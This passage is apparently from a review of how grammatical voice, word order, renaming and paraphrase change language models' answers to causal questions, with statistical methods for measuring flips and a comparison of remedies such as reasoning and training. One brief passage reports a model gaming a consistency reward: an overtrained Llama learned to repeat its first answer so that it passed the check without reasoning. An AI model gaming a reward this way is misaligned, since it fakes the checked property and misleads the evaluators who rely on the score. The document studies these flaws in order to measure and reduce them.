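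Choi applies a similar rule to multiple-choice questions, counting a question as "perfectly correct" only if the model is right under all eight option orders tested. Choi's main measure is based on how much accuracy varies across three wordings. On maths questions, the typical variation was 15 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral is more robust by this measure, but it was right only 34% of the time, compared with 74% for Llama. Measures of stability should therefore always be reported with accuracy.

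### Telling order of mention from voice

In the four main questions, direction and voice together determine which event comes first:

| Question | Direction | Voice | True cause comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does C cause E? | +1 | +1 | first (+1) |
| Is E caused by C? | +1 | −1 | second (−1) |
| Does E cause C? | −1 | +1 | second (−1) |
| Is C caused by E? | −1 | −1 | first (+1) |

The last column is the product of the two before it, so naming the true cause first is the statistical interaction of direction and voice.

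A test with only forward questions, or only reversed ones, can't separate the effect of word order from the effect of the passive, because changing the voice always changes the order. In the example, "yes" is 10 points less common in the forward passive than in the forward active, which is the order effect minus the passive effect (17.5 − 7.5). Among reversed questions, "yes" is 25 points more common in the passive, which is the sum of the two effects.

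Even with both directions, the calculation assumes that the passive itself matters equally for forward and reversed questions. If passives are simply harder when the answer is "no", the difference will look like an effect of order. More sentence forms can test this. The following questions all ask about the correct direction, and the answer to each is "yes":

| | Cause first | Effect first |
|---|---|---|
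| Active | Is lightning something that causes thunder? | Is thunder something that lightning causes? |
| Passive | Is lightning something that thunder is caused by? | Is thunder something that is caused by lightning? |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of order, and comparing the rows gives the effect of voice. All four questions share the frame "Is … something that …", which matters because unusual frames can change answers by themselves. Huang and colleagues found that it-clefts ("It is a certificate that …") changed the answers of all four models they tested more than passives did. The top-right and bottom-left questions are harder to read than the other two, but each row and each column contains one of them, so the extra difficulty largely cancels out. Swapping lightning and thunder gives four reversed questions.

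"Does thunder result from lightning?" is a more natural way to name the effect first without a passive, but it changes the verb. *Document-level Causal Relation Extraction with Knowledge-guided Binary Question Answering* (2024) compared "Does X cause Y?", "Is X a cause of Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" for relations described in a document. All three worked about equally well, with the passive slightly ahead. Both active questions name the cause first, so the result doesn't separate word order from voice, but it is a reason not to assume that passives always hurt performance.

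### Tests and intervals

The two answers about each pair should be analyzed together. McNemar's test does this, using only the pairs whose answers changed. If the passive made no difference, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. Among the forward questions, 14 of the 18 changes went from "yes" to "no", and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Among the reversed questions, 30 of the 35 changes went from "no" to "yes", and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 45,000 tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software for this test and for the intervals described next.

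McNemar's test detects only a net shift in judgments. If a model changed its answer on 40 pairs, 20 in each direction, the test would show no effect. Telling whether the wording caused those changes requires comparing them with how often the model changes its answer when the same wording is repeated.

For the effect of naming the true cause first, give each pair its own score, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

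score = (answer to "Does C cause E?" + answer to "Is C caused by E?" − answer to "Is E caused by C?" − answer to "Does E cause C?") / 2

The effect is the average score, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If shifts on the forward and reversed questions are unrelated, the standard error in the example is 3.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 24 points. For the effect of the passive, the interval runs from about 1 to 14 points, so 100 pairs are barely enough to establish an effect that small.

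The margin of error depends more on the number of pairs than on the number of answers. With ten repeats of each question, the example would have 4,000 answers. If the model always repeated itself, the repeats would add no information, but treating all the answers as independent would shrink the margin of error from 6.6 points to 2.9. Miller found an error of this kind in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. For causal questions, one can draw 100 pairs at random with replacement, keep every answer about each pair, recalculate the effect and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence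 interval.

Pairs that share events should be resampled as a group. Allein and colleagues' tens of thousands of links came from only 276 original pairs, and many of the links about one pair probably involve the same events. Confidence intervals for their results should therefore be based on resampling the 276 pairs.

Matching answers by question also makes comparisons between models more precise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments that match answers this way and average over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

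### Cycles and triplets

Answers about different pairs can also contradict one another. If a model's answers are that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, and the system being described has no feedback, at least one answer is wrong. Such a loop, called a cycle, can be found without knowing the correct answers.

Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, counted cycles in models' answers about published causal graphs. Asking about one pair of variables at a time produced few or no cycles in graphs of five to seven variables, but hundreds or thousands in larger ones. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 here, producing more than 10,000 cycles in Child, a graph of 20 variables. People with a technical education but no training in causality also produced cycles on two of the four small graphs they tried.

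The researchers' remedy is to ask about three variables at a time:

1. List every possible set of three variables.
2. Ask the model for the causal links within each set, and tell it not to create a cycle.
3. For each pair, take a majority vote over all the sets that contain it, and ask a stronger model to break ties.
4. Remove the least certain links if any cycles remain, and read off the causal order.

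A graph of 20 variables has 190 pairs but 1,140 triplets, and each pair appears in 18 of them. The table gives results for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 breaking ties. The last column counts the true causal links whose direction contradicts the resulting order.

| Graph | Cycles, one pair at a time | Cycles, triplets | True links in the wrong order, triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asia-M | 7 | 0 | 1 |
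| Alzheimer's | 684 | 0 | 4 |
| Child | over 3,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuropathic | over 5,000 | 0 | 3 |

The zero cycle counts are unsurprising because the prompt forbids cycles and the last step removes them. The order is better evidence, although 13 of the 22 variables in the Neuropathic graph ended up with no links. For the human volunteers, an answer key broke the ties, so their triplet results are an upper limit.

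The raw number of cycles is hard to interpret because it grows rapidly with the size of the graph. The share of triplets that form a cycle is easier to compare, and it would average a quarter if a model picked a direction for every pair at random. An absence of cycles can also mislead. A model that always takes the first-listed variable as the cause will produce a consistent order if the prompts all follow the same overall ordering of variables, so the order within each pair should be randomized.

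Researchers can use triplets to test robustness directly by looking at the individual answers before the vote. Adding a third variable may legitimately make a direct cause indirect, as when lung damage is added between smoking and respiratory disease. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore prefer to ask for the causal order, which stays the same. No third variable should make respiratory disease a cause of smoking, so an answer that reverses their order counts as a flip.

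### Changing a situation and changing it back

A model should also change its answer when the facts change, and return to its original answer when they change back. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) presents a test of this called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, invents a change to the situation and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match, whether or not they are correct.

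In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions of three types, and Phi-4 correctly calculates that 25 are OLED sets. It then adds a hypothetical promotion that sells five more smart TVs within the same total, which leaves 20 OLED sets. When it removes the promotion, it gets 25 again. In another example, Phi-4 calculates that a tube held 14 balls if a child has 62 toys in all, and 22 balls if the total is 70. To undo the change, it should only restore the total to 62, but it also removes two stuffed animals and gets 16 balls.

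Lin and colleagues tested small Llama, Phi and Qwen models on maths and programming problems. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent in this sense. The programming problems generally showed the opposite pattern, and on competition maths both scores were low. The researchers take the GSM8K gap as a sign of memorization. The toy example suggests a simpler explanation for some failures, since Phi-4's arithmetic was fine and its only mistake was writing a poor reversal.

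The test can also filter answers. The researchers sampled new responses until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised accuracy on altered GSM8K problems for most models, though the worked examples in the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy on one type of problem. On altered programming problems, filtering raised accuracy for the Llama models and lowered it for others. Using agreement as a reward in training gave slightly larger gains on the altered maths problems, but a model could learn simply to repeat its first answer, as one overtrained Llama model did.

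That shortcut is possible because all three answers appear in one response. A model that ignored the change would also pass. A better test for causal questions would use changes written by a person, ask each question in a new conversation and require the middle answer to change. For example, a model might read that a faulty switch cuts the power to a lamp, then that a backup battery keeps the lamp on, then that someone has removed the battery. Asked each time whether the fault makes the lamp go out, it should answer "yes", "no" and "yes". Lin and colleagues' problems are not about which of two events is the cause, so scores on them don't predict how a model would do on this version.

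### Flips that come from scoring

Some apparent flips are scoring errors. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors cause much of the prompt sensitivity that other researchers have reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored the open model Gemma 2 on a set of science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and another language model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation was half a point. This second method also made the rankings of four open models much more stable.

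First-token probabilities can misrepresent a model's answer to a causal question. Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. If a model would normally begin with an explanation, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.03. Rescaled to sum to 1, these count as a "no" with 60% confidence, although the explanation might have ended in "yes". Software that extracts written answers also makes mistakes. Navarro Carranza warns about programs that take the first capital letter they find, and so read "Answer: C" as a choice of A.

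A model's individual answers can change even when its overall accuracy stays stable. People checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 science questions in all 12 templates, and for 14% of the questions the model was right in some templates and wrong in others. Those changes must have nearly cancelled out, since overall accuracy barely moved. Across all six benchmarks, the model was right in some templates and wrong in others for 27% of the questions. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions, so their study doesn't cover a change from "cause" to "caused by".

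Bellibatlu and colleagues provide evidence that some flips are real. On their true/false task, every answer from Llama 3 8B was a usable "yes" or "no". Its answers matched on 99.8% of repeats but only 88.4% of rewordings, and errors in extracting the answers can't explain that gap. Nobody independent checked that the instructions were equivalent, so they may differ slightly in meaning. An earlier version of the benchmark had a worse fault, an instruction that reversed what "yes" and "no" stood for and made every model look inconsistent.

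To find out how much scoring contributes to flips on causal questions:

1. Save every response in full, and record how much probability "yes" and "no" have together as the first token.
2. Score the saved responses with a fixed rule, and count unusable answers separately for each wording.
3. Have people read all the responses that seem to flip and a random sample of the others, without seeing which wording produced them.
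4. Recalculate the flip rate from their readings, and compare it with the rates from the fixed rule and from the first-token probabilities.

Flips that disappear when people read the same responses were scoring errors. Hua and colleagues' comparison can't isolate scoring errors because their models chose among options under one method and wrote free answers under the other, so the models' behaviour may have changed along with the scoring. Using a language model instead of people in the third step would be cheaper, but Subasic and colleagues' results show that the model's judgments can depend on how its instructions are worded.

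## What model size, written reasoning and training change

The experiments on voice and word order used models from 2025 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated them on causal questions with models released in the second half of 2026, so it is unknown whether current models make the same mistakes. Related tests suggest that written reasoning often makes answers less sensitive to wording, but that model size alone doesn't reliably predict this sensitivity. Training also helps, though the gains don't always extend to wordings left out of the training.

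### Larger and newer models

Increasing model size has not reliably stopped rewording and word order from changing models' causal judgments. After fixed-order training, the largest Llama 2 model relied on order, as the smallest did. Renaming variables reduced accuracy almost as much in Yu and Zhou's larger models as in their smaller ones.

In tests on other kinds of question, larger models were not always less sensitive to wording. In Choi's test, accuracy on general-knowledge questions typically varied across wordings by 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for the 70B model and 10 for the 405B model. The drop from 22 to 11 comes partly from how Choi selected the questions. On maths questions, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters varied less than one with 30 billion.

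*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from size on a very different task. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, rated from 1 to 5 how well a robot in a video had carried out an instruction. The researchers paraphrased the instruction for the same video, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". A contradiction meant that one wording got a failing score (1 or 2) and another a passing score (4 or 5). When the paraphrases changed the sentence structure, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 contradicted itself on 16% of videos and the 27-billion-parameter version on 29%. The Qwen3-VL models showed no clear trend, with contradictions on 19% of videos at 8 billion parameters, 15% at 32 billion and 23% at 235 billion.

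The closest evidence on the newest models comes from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, on stories that describe how several variables affect one another, usually with a table of data. All twelve recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They had more trouble judging whether a question could be answered from the data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The average effect of irrigation on erosion can't be determined from the data without further assumptions, but seven models answered in all three attempts as if it could.

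Leban and colleagues also report that results stayed stable when they changed only the story and the variable names, but this is a form of renaming and doesn't test voice or order. A model that recovers the graph may still give inconsistent yes/no answers. GPT-4o could extract the right chain from a story told backward and then contradict it.

A high score on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *CCRV-Bench*, Gao, Wu and Chang (2026) asked models about causes and effects in photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 89.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.3%. When the researchers added demands, such as using symbols instead of object names, giving an object's coordinates or rejecting a false statement, Gemini's score fell by 29.7 points and GPT-5.5's by 10.4. Most of these demands make the task harder, so the losses don't measure sensitivity to wording.

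### Two causes of one effect

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) give the most detailed evidence that a model's causal judgments can stay stable when the prompt changes. They gave more than 20 models a task that psychologists had earlier given to 48 undergraduates. Each prompt describes two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society. The model is told the state of one or two of these variables and rates how likely another one is, from 0 to 100. One of the 11 questions is how likely the second cause is when the effect and the first cause are both present.

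The researchers varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- **Names:** familiar ones, or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig".
- **Irrelevant text:** none, or added sentences in filler Latin or from one of the other stories.
- **Answer format:** a number alone, or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number.

The prompts don't say how common or how strong the causes are, so no single number is correct. Dettki and colleagues therefore looked at whether a model's 11 answers fit together. They fitted a formula in which each cause can produce the effect on its own:

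P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability of the effect when both causes are absent. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the probability of the effect is 10% with no cause, 82% with one and 96% with both.

Four measures summarize the answers. The last column of the table shows them applied to this example, assuming each cause is present half the time.

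| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the stated causes | Average strength minus b | 0.7 |
| Fit to the formula | How well a formula fitted to ten questions predicts the eleventh (1 is perfect) | 1 |
| Explaining away | How much less likely one cause is, given the effect, when the other cause is present rather than absent | 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35 |
| False dependence | How much the presence of one cause changes the probability of the other when nothing is known about the effect | 0 |

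If rain and a sprinkler can both wet the grass, learning that it rained should make the sprinkler seem a less likely cause of wet grass. This inference is called explaining away. The students did too little of it, scoring about 0.1, and they treated the independent causes as related. Most models avoided both errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on all four measures in all eight conditions. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, were scattered when it answered directly and much closer together when it reasoned first. Several other models showed the same pattern. Irrelevant text reduced explaining away in many models, and written reasoning largely restored it.

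This is good evidence that some models can answer causal questions without relying on familiar names. It doesn't show that size was the reason, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons internally before answering, so even its direct answers may have benefited from reasoning. Individual answers could also change while the four measures stay steady. The study did not vary voice or order of mention, so it did not test the position heuristic.

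### What written reasoning improves

A test about positions in a line comes closer to the change from active to passive. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In a second version, they rewrote some sentences in the form "Bob is behind Amy". Like a change to the passive, this swaps the names without changing who is in front.

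The table gives results for GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, in percent. Guessing would get half of the answers right.

| People in line | Reasoning effort | Right, original | Right, rewritten | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| 4 to 1,024 | Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| 4 to 1,024 | High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 2,048 | None | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
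| 2,048 | Low | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| 2,048 | High | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the disagreement for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, the model failed on many of the rewritten versions even at high effort. Those prompts also presented the sentences differently, so length may not be the only cause. At low effort, the model was barely better than guessing on the rewritten version, so the 82.5% agreement doesn't show robustness.

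In the original version, the person at the front appears in only one sentence, always as the first name, so a model could answer every question correctly by assuming that the first-named person is in front. This shortcut would give the wrong answer to every question once all the sentences were rewritten. Compared with reshuffling the sentences, rewriting them all lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 9 points and GPT-5's, at minimal reasoning effort, by about 11. These drops are too small for either model to have relied on the shortcut consistently. When the sentences used "left" and "right" instead, both models did better on the rewritten version than on the original. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original left/right questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". The choice of words therefore affected the answers in ways that a preference for the first name doesn't explain.

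GPT-5-mini got 70% of the original front/behind questions right and 72% of the rewritten ones, yet its answers differed on a third of the pairs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and found no reliable average shift in the choices of four models. That average could hide similar changes in individual answers.

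With the robot videos, Jeung and colleagues found that reasoning made contradictions less common in GPT-5.1 but more common in Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the largest Qwen3-VL model. Random variation probably doesn't explain the contradictions in general, since scores varied about six times as much between paraphrases as between repeated runs of one wording. These results are a reason to test reasoning on causal questions, but not to expect it to fail, because judging a robot's progress from images is very different from deciding which of two events is the cause.

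Earlier evidence on causal questions is also mixed. Step-by-step prompts did not significantly improve GPT-4o's answers about backward stories. The three reasoning models that Allein and colleagues tested also changed their answers when the grammatical voice changed.

Reasoning also takes time and tokens. In Jiang and Zhai's test, when Qwen3.5-27B finished both answers in a pair within a limit of 24,000 tokens, the answers matched 99.9% of the time. This falls to 75.4% if unfinished pairs are counted as disagreements.

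### Similar questions with opposite answers

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, built the opposite of a rewording test, with questions that look alike but have different answers. One pair uses umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (no)
- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (yes)

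One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that answers a test question by recalling the most similar training question will get it wrong. Half of the pairs reverse the answers to stop models from learning that the first pattern always means "no". In one of these, more typing practice during a city's budget week causes faster typing, while the budget week causes neither the practice nor the faster typing.

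Wang and colleagues wrote such pairs for three causal structures: a common cause of two events, a chain of three events and a common effect of two causes. They compared four versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The first had no extra training, the second was trained on answers alone, and the third was trained on answers and written reasoning steps. The fourth started with the same steps, but the training gradually stopped rewarding the model for reproducing them, starting with the earliest tokens. The researchers hoped that the model would then reason internally. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test questions for each structure, in percent.

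| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning steps | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Gradually hidden steps | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

A score of 52.4% after training on answers suggests that this training taught the model almost nothing about these questions. Wang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the model matched questions by meaning. But a model that did this consistently would score close to 0%, because every test question has a nearly identical question in the training set with the opposite answer.

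The gains from reasoning steps may also come from the model learning facts about the tested events instead of a better way to reason. The steps describe how the three events are connected, and the test questions are about the same three events. For the first umbrella question, the steps would state that umbrella sales have no causal path to traffic jams and that the monsoon accounts for the link between them, which nearly gives away the answer to the second question. Testing the model on new events would distinguish the two explanations.

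The researchers also put an irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in the training examples. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points with ordinary reasoning steps and by 9.2 points with gradually hidden ones. The second fall was smaller partly because the hiding method removes the earliest tokens first, and the irrelevant passage came first.

### Training on several wordings

Choi trained three small models to handle paraphrases by teaching them to restate each question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the same option was still correct. The table shows the effect on accuracy (in percent) and on the typical variation across three wordings (in percentage points). The variation is calculated from Choi's consistency scores.

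| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B | General knowledge | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

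Variation fell in five of the six comparisons. Llama became more consistent on maths but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Only the trained models got a prompt telling them to paraphrase the question first, so the test can't show how much of the change came from training. The same two models wrote the paraphrases for training and testing, so it is unclear whether the gains extend to paraphrases from other sources. None of the questions was specifically about causal direction.

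Jiang and Zhai tested unseen wordings by training Qwen3.5-9B on other relations and holding back "front" and "behind". After supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, it scored 100% on the relations it had practised. On the held-back words, its answers to the two wordings of a question agreed about 57% of the time, as they had before training. Adding a penalty for disagreement between wordings made little difference. The penalty in Yu's Vernier method also added little beyond training on both versions of each question.

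Reinforcement learning did better. The model sampled four answers to each prompt and earned a reward for each one:

reward = 1 if correct + half of a bonus for agreement across wordings

The bonus counts only agreement beyond what a general preference for "yes" or "no" would produce. On "front" and "behind", agreement rose from 57.3% to 73.3%, and accuracy on the original version rose from 55.6% to 81.2%. Average agreement on twelve relations absent from training rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. These figures may be slightly optimistic because they come from the better of two training runs, chosen by agreement on those same twelve relations. For lines of 256 people or more, agreement on "front" and "behind" was still below chance. The two kinds of training used different data and amounts of computation, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is better in general.

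Jeung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases. When the paraphrases changed the sentence structure, contradictions fell from 16.8% of videos to 4.8%. Much of this drop may come from learning to score robot videos rather than from the penalty, since another 4-billion-parameter model trained for that task without the penalty produced contradictions on 7.2%.

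### Training on many kinds of causal question

Training can also cover a wider range of causal questions instead of more paraphrases of each one. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 66,603 training questions of 18 types from structural causal models. They expressed the questions in mathematical symbols, Python code and prose. Before training, Qwen3-8B got 35.4% right in symbols, 19.8% in prose and 16.1% in code, although the questions came from the same range of causal structures.

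Training on one form carried over only partly to the others. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on a single form raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form and 7.6 on the other two. Training on the full mixture raised it by an average of 23.7 points. The researchers also reduced the share of questions that a model could answer with a simpler calculation than the intended one, a known weakness of CLadder.

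Training also raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven benchmarks from other researchers, from 58.4% to 68.1%. On Corr2Cause, whose problems use only letters as names, its score rose from 32.3% to 47.7%. The main experiments don't compare answers to paraphrased, passive or reordered versions of the same question, so these accuracy gains don't show whether the trained models change their answers less often.

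### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in cost and in how well their benefits carry over to new wordings:

| Remedy | What it needs | What improved | Did it carry over to unseen wordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | More tokens for each answer | Stability under new names and irrelevant text; agreement on "front" and "behind" | Works without training on particular wordings, but gave mixed results on robot videos |
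| Extracting the causal chain | An extra step, and events that form a chain | GPT-4o's answers about backward stories | Untested on passive questions |
| Averaging over paraphrases | Several queries for each question | Fewer contradictory scores for robot videos | Covers only the kinds of wording included |
| Varying word order in training text | Control over the text | Weaker preference for a fixed order in Llama 2 | Unknown for pairs that appear in one order |
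| Training on names and placeholders | Paired questions and access to the model's parameters | Accuracy on renamed CLadder questions | Only partly; one model became more sensitive to new placeholders |
| Training on paraphrases | Paraphrases and access to parameters | Less variation in five of six comparisons | Unknown, because the same models wrote all the paraphrases |
| Training on reasoning steps | Worked reasoning and access to parameters | Accuracy on similar questions with opposite answers | Yes for new questions about the same events; new events untested |
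| Reinforcement learning with an agreement bonus | Answers that a program can check and access to parameters | Agreement and accuracy on ordering questions | Yes for twelve unseen relations, but not for long lines |
| Training on many causal question types | A large question generator and access to parameters | Accuracy on seven outside benchmarks | Partly across forms; flips not measured |

Two other methods can catch unreliable answers by checking for contradictions between answers to different questions. One is to ask about three variables at a time, and the other is to change a situation and then change it back. Neither compares two wordings of the same question.

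The best evidence that training carries over to new wordings comes from reinforcement learning, but it covers only questions about order and comparison. Researchers could easily apply the same design to causal questions by training a model on verbs such as "produce" and "trigger" in both the active and passive voice, then testing it on "cause" and "caused by".

People who can't train a model can ask it the same question in several ways and tell it to reason before answering. But if its answers to the active and passive versions disagree, averaging them won't show which one is right.
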